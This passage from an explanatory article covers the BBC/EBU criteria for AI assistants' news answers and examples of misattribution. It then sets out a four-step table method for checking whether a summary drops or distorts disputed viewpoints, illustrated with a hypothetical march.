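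Insights did better when people were divided. Matt K. Lewis, a conservative columnist, had criticized the Trump administration's deportations. Insights added the counterpoint that supporters of tighter immigration rules believed the rules protected American workers. That is a common position on a policy question, and Lewis called the counterpoints "very fair". People could also reasonably differ about how a city should mark an anniversary like the one in Arellano's column. A system designed to add an opposing view to every column needs to find that kind of question, or be allowed to add nothing.

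### What the broadcasters ask of an answer

The BBC and the EBU turned the faults from their audit of assistants into a guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). It gives four criteria for a good answer to a news question:

- **Accuracy.** The facts are right and up to date. Quotations match the source word for word, and the answer names the right speaker.
- **Context.** The answer includes the facts and viewpoints that a reader needs, and conveys how certain each statement is.
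- **Opinion and fact.** The answer marks opinions as opinions and attributes them to the people who hold them. It keeps any judgment of the assistant's own separate from its sources' views.
- **Sourcing.** Sources support all the key claims and are relevant and easy to check. The answer discloses any partisan ties they have.

Under the second criterion, an answer fails if it omits an important viewpoint, ignores the relative strength of opposing opinions, or implies a consensus that does not exist. By that standard, adding the Klan notes was as much a fault as leaving out the march's organizers would have been.

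Other examples in the toolkit show that including every claim is not enough. The Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Perplexity why Ukraine can't join NATO. The answer said that a country cannot join during a war and that Ukraine's possible membership was a reason for the Russian invasion, but it did not make clear that these positions came from opposing sides of the war. When the BBC asked about President Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that the person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance. Useful attribution includes any connection that might affect how much a reader trusts the speaker.

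The toolkit describes what a good answer contains, but not how to tell when a viewpoint is missing. The journalists who found its examples already knew the stories. Anyone else has to compare the summary with several reports, and it helps to do this in a fixed order.

### A procedure for checking a summary

The following procedure combines DiverseSumm's coverage test with the toolkit's attribution requirement. It needs only the source reports and a sheet of paper.

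1. **List the disputed questions.** Do this from the reports before reading the summary, because the summary's own framing can hide a question. Include questions that only one report answers.
2. **Tabulate each source's answer.** Name the speaker as well as the outlet. If a report does not mention something, write "not mentioned", since silence is not a denial.
3. **Mark what survives in the summary.** For each answer, note whether the summary keeps it with its speaker, keeps it without one, changes it or omits it. Also note anything in the summary that is not in the table.
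4. **Ask whether the evidence favours one side.** Find out what each answer rests on, who had a chance to observe the event and who has an interest in the outcome. Ten copies of one police statement count once.

For the march, the first two steps produce this table:

| Question | Police (A) | Organizers (B) | Hospital (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the violence? | Marchers | Police | Could not say |
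| Did marchers throw bottles? | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Did police charge? | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| How many people were hurt? | 12 officers | 60 marchers | 31 patients |

The table contains eight answers. Only the first row is a real conflict. The last row still belongs because a summary can easily combine its numbers wrongly.

In the merged summary, marchers threw bottles, police "responded" by charging, and 72 people were hurt, 31 of whom needed hospital treatment. Applying the third step shows that the summary keeps four of the eight answers without attributing any of them: the bottles, the charge, the 31 patients and, through the word "responded", the police's answer to who started the violence. It omits the organizers' and the hospital's answers to that question, and replaces the separate counts of 12 officers and 60 marchers with a total that no source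 gave. The table therefore shows that the summary favors the police's account on the one question in dispute.

The attributed summary gives the accounts of the police, the organizers and the hospital in turn. It keeps all eight answers and identifies who gave each one. None of the answers remain in the bland version, in which police and marchers "clashed" and dozens were hurt.

The fourth step shows that the police and the organizers are both parties to the dispute and that neither report offers independent evidence. The hospital has no stake in who is to blame, but its staff saw the injuries but not the start of the violence. The evidence therefore favours neither side, and the summary should give both accounts in comparable detail. If a video later shows that police charged first, the summary should open with that and add that it contradicts the police account.

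The same step would have revealed the problem with the Klan column. Someone who listed "Was the 1920s Klan a hate-driven movement?" as a disputed question would have had to ask what evidence supported each answer, and would have had no reason to present the answers as equally credible.

Nobody has tested this procedure, and two people could list different questions for the same reports. A simple trial would have pairs of editors fill in the table separately for the same stories and compare the results. The procedure also takes far longer than reading the summary, so it suits editors, auditors and developers better than someone glancing at a phone. That reader can at least check whether the most important claim has a named speaker behind it, and open a source if it doesn't.

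The table cannot show a report that the search missed, so before starting, the checker should ask who was involved in the event and whether at least one report includes a statement from each of them.
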